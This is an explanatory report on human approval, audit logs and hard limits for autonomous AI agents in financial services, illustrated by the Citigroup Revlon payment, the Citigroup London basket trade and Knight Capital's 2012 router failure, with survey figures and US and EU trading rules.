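# Human approval and audit logging for autonomous AI actions in financial services

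## What approval and logging of AI actions mean in finance

Financial firms use human approval and audit logging to control software that can act on their behalf. An approval, or sign-off, is a recorded decision by an authorised person that a specified action may go ahead. An audit log is a time-stamped record of each proposal, the rules that applied to it, the person who decided and the action that followed. Banks used both controls long before AI, having a second employee sign large payments and keeping the paper records.

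Approval and logging matter again because banks, brokers, insurers and payment firms now use AI agents, which plan steps and carry them out through connected tools such as a payment or order system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes agents in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and pursue complex goals made up of several tasks. An action here is a step that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, an order, a credit decision or an altered record. Reading a file or drafting a memo is not an action.

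Greg Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists the risks that concern FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that the result is hard to trace.

### From advice to action

In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *The Mills Review*, which describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) divides this shift into four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously.

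A lender's credit agent shows the difference. At the lowest level it collects an applicant's data and summarises the file, and a loan officer does the rest. With authority to recommend, it proposes loan terms, which the officer can accept or ignore. An agent that acts with approval issues the offer itself once the officer has signed off. An agent that acts alone approves, refuses or prices the loan, and the applicant may have the answer before anyone at the bank has looked at the case. Han draws the same ladder for other financial work:

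| Work | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price the loan |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute trades and adapt |
| Money-laundering alerts | Retrieve evidence | Recommend an outcome | Close or escalate the case | Monitor and act |
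| Wealth management | Bring up information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance the portfolio |

The same model could do all four jobs, but its mistakes would have different consequences. A wrong summary does little harm as long as an officer reads the file behind it, whereas a wrong refusal has already reached the applicant, and the bank has to explain it. When an agent acts alone, the firm also loses the evidence that people leave without planning to, such as a signature, an email or a colleague whom an examiner can question, and has only the records it arranged to store.

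One agent often works at more than one level of autonomy. For example, a firm can let it act alone on small sums but require a person's approval for large ones.

### One payment, from proposal to execution

Suppose an insurer owes a software supplier $240,000 and uses an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads the invoice, matches it to the purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and drafts an instruction with the payee, account number, amount and due date. At this point, before any money has moved, the log should hold the draft, the time, the agent's identity and the documents it read.

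Ordinary software, separate from the agent, now checks the draft against the insurer's rules. Some rules are hard blocks, which stop an action. For example, the insurer might refuse every payment to a company missing from its supplier list. A soft block is a warning that the user can override, such as a notice that this supplier changed its bank details last week. The insurer has also given the agent a mandate, which is advance authority to act within stated limits. This one covers payments of up to $50,000 to listed suppliers until the end of the year. An invoice for $12,000 would go through without review. The $240,000 invoice is over the limit, so the software escalates the proposal, which means sending it to a reviewer because it meets a set condition. In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers of this kind, according to CNA's *Global financial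 watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The log records each rule and its result.

The reviewer is the person who approves or rejects the payment. Under maker-checker, an old banking control, whoever prepares a transaction must not also approve it. Here the agent prepared the payment, so the insurer needs a checker who is independent of the agent. A second copy of the same agent would be a poor checker because it could easily repeat the first copy's mistake. For the same reason, the reviewer should open the invoice and the supplier's record rather than rely on the agent's summary of them. The log records the reviewer's name, the time, the material shown on the screen and the decision.

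The $240,000 payment waits for that decision, so the insurer has a human in the loop. For the small payments, it has a human on the loop, which means the payments run without waiting while a supervisor monitors them and can intervene.

The reviewer approves one payment of a specific amount to a specific account, so the payment system should compare the final instruction with the approved version before releasing any money. If the account number has changed, or the agent submits the instruction a second time, the approval does not cover the new instruction and the system should refuse it. The log stores the instruction as sent, with the bank's confirmation. Without these records, an auditor could see that somebody approved a payment but not whether it was the payment that was sent.

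The insurer chooses how many of its payments need approval. Approval coverage is the share of an agent's actions that a person must approve before they run. If invoices above $50,000 need approval, and 40 of the 1,000 invoices the agent handles each month exceed that limit, coverage is 4%. A lower limit would send more invoices to a reviewer and make more suppliers wait for payment. Review can also be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology chief at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, against 20 to 25% for the model's computing charges. The figures cover one workflow, and Pan expects them to differ elsewhere.

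### What an approval is for

Pan argues that a bank should be able to name the risk that a human checkpoint is meant to reduce and should find out whether the checkpoint reduces it. This is the right test for approvals meant to catch errors. The reviewer needs the information, time and power to say no. The firm can count how often reviewers stop or change an action and how often they approve a bad one. Two common failures are automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to a different decision.

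But firms also ask for signatures so that someone is accountable for the result. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may still be needed for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, in which case a low rejection rate is not an argument against it. A signature does not move responsibility out of the firm, however. The FCA and three other UK regulators said in October 2026 that the autonomy of personal agents, which buy things and deal with businesses for their users, does not reduce the deploying organisation's duty to comply with the rules. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that statement, along with the FCA's view that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems. A firm can assign that kind of responsibility to whoever runs the system without having anyone sign individual payments. This may also be fairer, because a reviewer who gets twenty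 seconds per case is blamed for errors that nobody could have found in that time.

A law may require that a person make a decision, or that a customer can have a person review it. The firm must then provide human involvement that meets the law's terms, even if it already catches errors well by other means. Regulators do not always require this much. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission wants controls in proportion to an application's authority and potential impact, and does not prescribe human approval of every output or action.

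The insurer's $240,000 payment shows that a control can serve one of these purposes and fail another. If the reviewer approves 300 payments in a morning by reading the agent's summaries, the insurer has a record of who approved each one but little protection against a forged invoice. Automatically comparing the account number with the supplier list would probably catch more forgeries, but it would leave no individual to answer for the payment and would not satisfy a rule that required a human decision.

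### The log and the agent's own account

An audit log should consist of entries that the rule checker, the approval screen and the payment system each write at the time of an action, rather than the agent's own explanations. An agent asked why it paid an invoice will usually give a fluent answer, but the model generates that answer after the event, and it can be wrong about what happened.

Han makes a related distinction between an explanation and an execution trace, the stored record of how an action came about, including the agent's calls to other software and handoffs between agents. A firm that logs only the result has no record of that process. A plausible explanation may not match what happened, and running the agent again doesn't settle whether it does, because the agent can reach the same result by another route.

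A bank also cannot rely on filling gaps in its records later. In Han's experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal, and the refreshed model's explanation does not account for it. Suppliers update AI models on their own schedules, so a bank can have this problem without changing anything itself.

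Han calls the resulting shortfall the Verifiability Gap and defines it as

G = max(0, ρ − V)

where ρ is the verification that the agent's authority demands and V is the verification that the retained evidence can supply. Its size depends on who is asking, what standard of proof applies and how much time has passed. Suppose the insurer raises its agent's mandate from $50,000 to $500,000 and leaves the log as it was. Then ρ goes up, V stays put, and a gap can open even if every payment is correct. Accuracy does not enter the formula at all, which is a useful reminder that a good log says little about whether the decisions were good.

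Firms also want logs to be tamper-evident, so that an auditor can detect any later change or deletion. One common method adds to each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so editing any entry causes a mismatch. This method cannot detect a step that nobody recorded.

### How far firms let agents act alone

The newest figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

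| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% |
| Executing actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows. The 2% has drawn most of the attention, but the 46% is at least as interesting on the question of approval. An agent that executes within predefined rules may well act without anyone approving each action, as the insurer's agent does below $50,000. So a person does not necessarily approve every action at the other 98% of firms.

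The firms are cautious about which tasks they give agents. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Productivity and coding agents were the most widespread. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), most deployed agents make recommendations, while people decide and execute. The largest trading houses appear to be similarly cautious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

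These figures are self-reported and describe only the participating firms. They also count each firm equally, although AI use varies widely between firms. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the high-materiality ones. A percentage of firms therefore doesn't measure the share of AI actions that are approved, since one large bank could run more unapproved actions than dozens of small ones.

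Surveys elsewhere give figures that are hard to reconcile. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator found that 30% of 20 large institutions were using agents and another 25% were piloting them. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports a Hong Kong Academy of Finance study that found 13% of financial institutions using agents and 56% planning to. The regulator sampled large institutions, which may explain much of that difference. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The 93% is far higher than Britain's 2%, probably because it reflects a looser meaning of "autonomy" that includes agents working within fixed rules.

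Companies in general seem more willing than financial firms to let agents handle money. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders across all sectors, and 21% of their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions. Organisations with other safeguards were more willing to drop prior human approval. Of the 6% that could monitor most of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without such approval, compared with 33% of the rest. EY cautions that this is a correlation.

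The previous British survey, in 2024, counted uses of AI instead of firms, so it can't be used to show a trend. It found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, in which some firms doubted that humans could keep approving individual actions as agents spread. Several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do.

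## Two Citigroup errors that approvals and warnings did not stop

Human approval failed to stop costly errors well before banks had AI agents. Two cases at Citigroup are unusually well documented because courts examined one and regulators the other. In August 2020, three people handled and approved a payment in which the bank sent out about $894 million by mistake. In May 2022, a London trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares instead of the intended $58 million.

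### The Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them the outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money, three years before the loan was due. Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in the February 2021 trial judgment, and the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) repeats his account almost word for word.

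A few lenders were swapping their part of the loan for a new loan, and Revlon had decided to pay every lender the interest due so far. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Unless they did so correctly, Flexcube would wire the principal to the lenders.

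To divert the money, the employee preparing the payment had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The bank's manual listed all three, but the employee filled in only PRINCIPAL. The screenshot in the judgment, which Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* discusses, makes the mistake easy to understand. It shows the word "principal" next to an internal account, as someone checking the payment would hope to see.

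Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, a version of maker-checker with three people. The maker entered the payment, and the checker reviewed it and emailed the approver that the principal was set to go to the wash account. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that the one field was enough.

When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed one more warning, which stated that funds would leave the bank and included a prompt to continue. The warning did not give an amount, and the checker expected funds to leave because the lenders were due their interest, so the checker clicked yes. Citibank discovered the error the next day, and the approver at first reported a fault in Flexcube.

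Some lenders returned the money, but ten investment managers acting for other lenders kept about $500 million. Furman ruled in their favour, under a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in September 2022. The debt was not yet due, and the judges found that the managers had enough information to suspect a mistake, because Revlon appeared deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30% of face value. Citibank settled with all ten that December, 28 months after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

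### Why three approvals were not three checks

The three reviewers looked at the same setting and misunderstood it in the same way, even though they seemed fairly independent. The maker and checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the approver was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware. But the approver had the checker's email, which stated the conclusion the approver was supposed to test.

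Nobody compared the payment with a separate source, such as the money Revlon had sent Citibank that afternoon for the interest. The outgoing wires totaled more than 100 times that amount. A clerk who knew nothing about Flexcube could have spotted the problem by comparing the two totals.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each reviewer catches 80% of errors, an invented figure, and so misses 20%. If the reviewers miss errors independently, the chance that an error gets past all three is

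0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If the reviewers all rely on the same misleading screen, whatever fools one fools the others, and the chance is 20%, the same as with a single reviewer.

Most firms are probably somewhere in between. If the screen hides one error in ten from everybody, a reviewer who catches 80% of all errors misses one-ninth of the visible errors. The chance of an error passing three such reviewers is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

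| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | One error in ten fools everyone | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle column, a third reviewer catches one more error in a hundred and a fourth catches almost no additional errors, but each costs as much as the first and adds to the delay. The bank would do better to give the second reviewer different evidence.

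In April 2024 Citigroup mistakenly credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. An employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, but a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the transaction was posted (Fortune, 2025). The third employee was looking at the transaction's effect on the balances, where such a large error was hard to miss.

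No money left the bank. According to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that its other controls would have stopped it. The article also cites an internal report of ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, down from 13 the year before. Large errors are evidently common enough for a big bank to count them, though most never become losses.

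### The London basket trade

The 2022 error occurred on 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, when a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader's usual spreadsheet tool was not working, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, which had one field for the value of the shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At more than $7,600 a unit, this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

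According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader did check the total, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was down. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. Without the feed, the system substituted a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

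At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. To read them all, the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large British banks and investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks among the 711. The others were soft blocks, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling by clicking once on "Override soft warnings".

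The most useful warning was at the bottom. The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, and this basket was more than 4,000 times that limit. But the warning depended on the same missing price data and gave no total. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) quotes it: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." Wave notional is the system's term for the basket's total value.

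After the override, a final pop-up correctly listed 291 orders worth about $196 billion and asked the trader to confirm them. The trader clicked OK. The orders began to reach the bank's trading system at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most about 40 seconds on both pop-ups.

The FCA's figures make it possible to follow the basket through the bank's systems:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
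| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders on entry | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The bank sold shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

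The soft warnings did not stop any of the sales. Automatic blocks and suspensions did the most to limit them, and the trading algorithm helped because it was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Who noticed, and how

Citigroup was also supposed to have a human on the loop. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to another desk, which usually handled clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and did not pass them on. It was busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and it phoned around the firm and read the newswires to find out.

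A separate risk team was monitoring for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email about the incident at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the basket. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake partly by luck, after opening the bank's risk system at 09:07 to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed a growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. The trader went back to the order, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the sales began. As with the $81 trillion credit, a system that recorded results exposed the error.

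The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000. The fines totalled £61.6 million after each regulator took off 30% for settling. In the same month BaFin, the German regulator, fined Citigroup's German securities firm €12,975,000 for ineffective controls on erroneous orders.

Earlier warnings contributed a good deal to the size of the PRA's fine. Two internal reviews in 2020 found that managers in the share-trading business were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits. In November of that year, a trader on the desk that later made the $444 billion error closed a pop-up warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The warning was correct, and the bank suffered a small loss. The trader said such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

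Habit seems the most likely reason the 2022 trader clicked through the warnings so quickly, although neither regulator says what the trader was thinking. People who see a warning every day and find nothing wrong learn to dismiss it as part of placing an order. The bank could have seen this habit in its records if anyone had counted the overrides.

### What a reviewer should see

An approval screen should show the consequence of the action first. For the Revlon payment, such a screen would have stated that $902 million was about to leave the bank, next to the $7.8 million that Revlon had provided. The three reviewers instead saw an account setting, and had to know how Flexcube worked to infer where the money would go. Flexcube's warning could have made up for this if it had included the amount.

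The expected figure matters as much as the actual one. The London trader had just dismissed a long list and may no longer have been reading, so even a total as absurd as $196 billion could go unnoticed. The warning "You are selling 3,400 times the amount in your hedge instruction" would have been harder to miss. To generate it, the software needs the intended amount from a source other than the order form, such as the client's instruction. A firm could also require the reviewer to type the amount from the original document before approving anything large. This would add perhaps ten seconds, and a reviewer typing "58 million" under a total of $196 billion would find it hard to miss the difference. Neither regulator tested these designs, so how much they would help is a guess.

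Missing data should stop the action. Citigroup's system replaced an unknown price with −1 and calculated a total that happened to look right. If the software cannot value an order, the reviewer cannot know its value either, and the order should wait until somebody supplies the price.

The number of warnings also needs to come down. The FCA criticised the system for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling would probably have slowed this trader, but someone who has to page through 40 screens several times a week will soon learn to do it without reading. Most of the 711 lines repeated one of two warnings, that an order was too large in value or too large for the share's normal trading volume. The system could have summarised them in a few lines, with the worst first, and left the details for anyone who wanted them.

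The log should record what was on the reviewer's screen and how long the reviewer looked at it. In the Revlon case, a log of names and times would have shown no problem, since the right three people approved in the right order. In London, the entry "trader overrode soft warnings" would have been accurate but nearly useless. An auditor could have judged that approval much better from a record showing that only 18 of 711 lines were visible, the total was unavailable, and the trader looked for less than 40 seconds.

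### Limits that a reviewer should not be able to override

Citigroup's hard blocks failed in London because they applied to each order separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but nothing limited the basket as a whole, so 291 orders totaling $196 billion passed. The firm's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion on the day of the error. Both British regulators concluded that such a limit would have prevented the London incident. The firm added one in London eleven days after the error and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million.

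Choosing the limit for a hard block is harder than it looks in hindsight. A $4 billion limit is 69 times the trade the London trader intended, and it would let through a mistaken sale of $3 billion. But the client's trade that morning was worth more than $1 billion, so a much lower limit could have interrupted ordinary business. A hard block works best for amounts the desk would never trade on purpose. Below that level, the firm has to rely on soft warnings and reviewers, which is another reason to keep the warnings few and readable.

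An order's size relative to the market is a good second limit. Citigroup blocked orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume if they went straight to an exchange, but not if they went through its own trading algorithms. The FCA found that the same rule, applied to those algorithms, would have stopped every order in the basket. A similar limit for payments would compare the money going out with the money received or authorised for the purpose. This would have caught the Revlon error at any amount much above the interest due, without a fixed maximum payment.

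A hard block also has to be difficult to change. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in roughly a year without the approval that the firm's policy required, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. They did not know they needed approval. Of those changes, 31 were increases. Someone outside the trading desk should approve a higher limit, and the log should record the old value, the new one and the reason. A temporary change should also have an end date. In March 2020, when markets were volatile, staff raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error.

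Controls can also be switched off by accident. In 2021 a software fault at Citigroup disabled a check for duplicate orders for four months. The firm found out when its system sent more than a million orders for one company's shares in about half an hour and the exchange noticed. Citigroup had been testing its controls one system at a time. Sending a deliberately bad order through the whole chain of systems in a test environment would be a better way to find gaps between the controls.

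European regulators have since moved in this direction for automated orders. ESMA, the EU markets authority, issued guidance in February 2026 that made hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommended soft ones, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

### How far the lesson carries over to agents

People who approve an AI agent's actions can share a blind spot in almost the same way. If three people at the insurer relied on the agent's summary to approve its $240,000 invoice, and the agent had misread the account number, all three would see the wrong number in a tidy paragraph. This is worse than the Flexcube screen in one way, because the agent that misread the number also wrote the summary.

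Limits on totals matter more with agents. The insurer's agent may pay up to $50,000 without approval, so five payments of $48,000 would cover the whole invoice without review. This could happen even if the agent wasn't trying to evade the rule, since a supplier might offer to split the bill. A weekly limit on the total paid to each supplier would prevent this, much as a basket limit would have done in London.

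Hard blocks also work well for AI agents, because they do not depend on who made the mistake. A $4 billion limit stops a $444 billion basket whether a trader mistyped it or an agent misunderstood a request, as long as the agent cannot change the limit.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. In both cases, people made the original mistakes and the software did what they told it to do. An agent that had read the Flexcube manual might have filled in all three fields, and would be less likely than a tired trader to put a number in the wrong box. But it might make other mistakes, such as accepting a forged document, and repeat them across hundreds of payments before anyone checked. The Citigroup cases also can't show whether people check an AI's work less carefully than a colleague's. Experiments on reviewers address that question more directly.

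Both cases are famous because the controls failed. Nobody has published how many bad payments Citibank's six-eye procedure stopped in the same years, and the number may be large. The evidence is stronger for changing what reviewers look at than for removing them.

Agents could make such errors considerably worse by leaving less time to stop them. The London trader needed 14 minutes to find and cancel the basket, and the algorithm had sold only $1.4 billion by then because it was designed to sell slowly. The Revlon wires had no such delay, and recovering the last of the money took more than two years. An agent that makes instant payments is closer to the Revlon case. A firm could hold large payments for an hour after approval so that someone looking at account balances has a chance to object. The wait would hardly affect the supplier with the $240,000 invoice, but it could be a problem for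 a customer buying a house that afternoon.

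## Automated trading: approving the system and not each order

Stock markets became too fast for people to approve each order well before AI agents existed. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore shifted human control from individual orders to the program as a whole. People approve the program before it goes live, set limits that software applies to every order, watch the results and shut the program down if something goes wrong. Knight Capital, a US broker, did not have adequate controls of this kind when a fault in its order router cost it more than $460 million in August 2012.

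### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split each customer order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

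The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written router code for it. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Reusing the switch was harmless as long as the old function was gone.

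Power Peg had also stopped working properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would send orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

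When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, which led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

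That is about 1,500 trades a second, losing roughly $10 million a minute. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each trade would have needed more than 11,000 hours. Reviewing the 212 customer orders would have taken only 35 minutes, but it would not have helped, because the orders were correct. The error came later, when the system was trading too fast for a person to approve each trade.

Knight had warning of the fault before the market opened. Between 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The message was short and pointed to the actual fault, unlike the long list of warnings at Citigroup, but no one at Knight was responsible for reading it.

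After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

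Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event, but such a check only catches mistakes somebody has thought to look for. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That comparison would probably have been more valuable, since it would have exposed the problem whatever the cause. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk had left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send bad orders.

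### Rule 15c3-5 in the United States

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic market, including those that let customers use their connection. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

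A broker must first set up its controls and describe them in writing. It keeps the description in its official records so that examiners can compare it with the systems in use. Knight's description left out a trading desk until July 2012, a year after the rule took effect.

The controls must work before an order reaches the market. They must stop orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule covers orders both individually and over a short period, which matters because each of Knight's child orders was small, and its trades averaged about 100 shares. Other controls must ensure that the firm complies with regulatory requirements for trading.

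The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these limits so that customers can't loosen their own. SEC staff allow a narrow exception, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. A broker may assign specific regulatory controls to a customer by contract if the customer is a broker-dealer, is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account.

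At least once a year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC treated this as a violation, although it was a drafting mistake that the chief executive had not noticed. More seriously, in the reviews behind the certificate, Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive relied on other people's conclusions, much as the approver of the Revlon payment had relied on the checker's email.

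### The European rules

The EU's version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), has applied since January 2018 and goes into more detail on testing and launch. Suppose a broker wants to launch a program that sells large blocks of shares in small pieces over a day.

The broker must test the program away from its live systems, including under stressed market conditions, and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. The broker must also set limits on the number of different securities the program may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of markets it may use. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch, and later any substantial update. The broker records the date and nature of every material change to the software, who made it and who approved it.

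Once the program is running, software checks each order against limits on price, value and volume, and caps the number of messages sent. A throttle counts how often the program has repeated its strategy and, at a set number, switches the program off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If a check blocks an order, the broker may override it only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, and the risk department must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it. People therefore still approve some orders individually, but the share is close to zero.

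The trader in charge of the program and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time. Alerts have to appear within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's average rate, a firm would make about 7,400 trades and lose about $850,000 in five seconds, before anyone had read the alert.

In an emergency, the broker needs to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. It also does not by itself stop a program from sending new orders, so the broker needs a separate plan for shutting the program down without disrupting the market.

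Each year the risk department writes a validation report on the trading systems and how the firm governs them. Internal audit checks the report and senior management approves it. As part of the validation, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months.

Several of these requirements correspond closely to what Knight lacked:

| Problem at Knight | EU requirement |
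|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation on the eight servers | A designated person reviews each material change |
| The router kept trading for completed customer orders | A throttle switches the program off after a set number of repeats |
| The $2 million account limit could not stop an order | Software blocks orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits |
| The monitoring screen sent no alerts | Alerts appear within five seconds |
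| Staff attempted repairs while the router was trading | The firm has a shutdown plan and can cancel all open orders |

The rules alone are not enough. Britain kept them after leaving the EU, but they did not prevent Citigroup's 2022 basket trade, which caused a sudden fall in Nordic share prices. ESMA and national regulators then examined firms' pre-trade controls and found that most firms had such controls, but their quality varied.

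ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) was the result. It is non-binding, although the hard blocks it describes are already compulsory under the regulation. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader can override it, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. For soft blocks, the briefing recommends that traders have to take an active step to override the warning, such as re-entering the order details. It also recommends that firms count how often each control is triggered.

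ESMA expects limits on the parent order and on the running total of its child orders. It says these limits are meant to prevent loops in the program that executes the orders, like the one Knight Capital's router was in.

### Who decided, and when

Firms that trade at high frequency must record every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. The European Commission's format covers the client, the security, the price and quantity, and the time of the decision to trade. One field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision within the firm. The firm enters a national identification number for a person or a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm.

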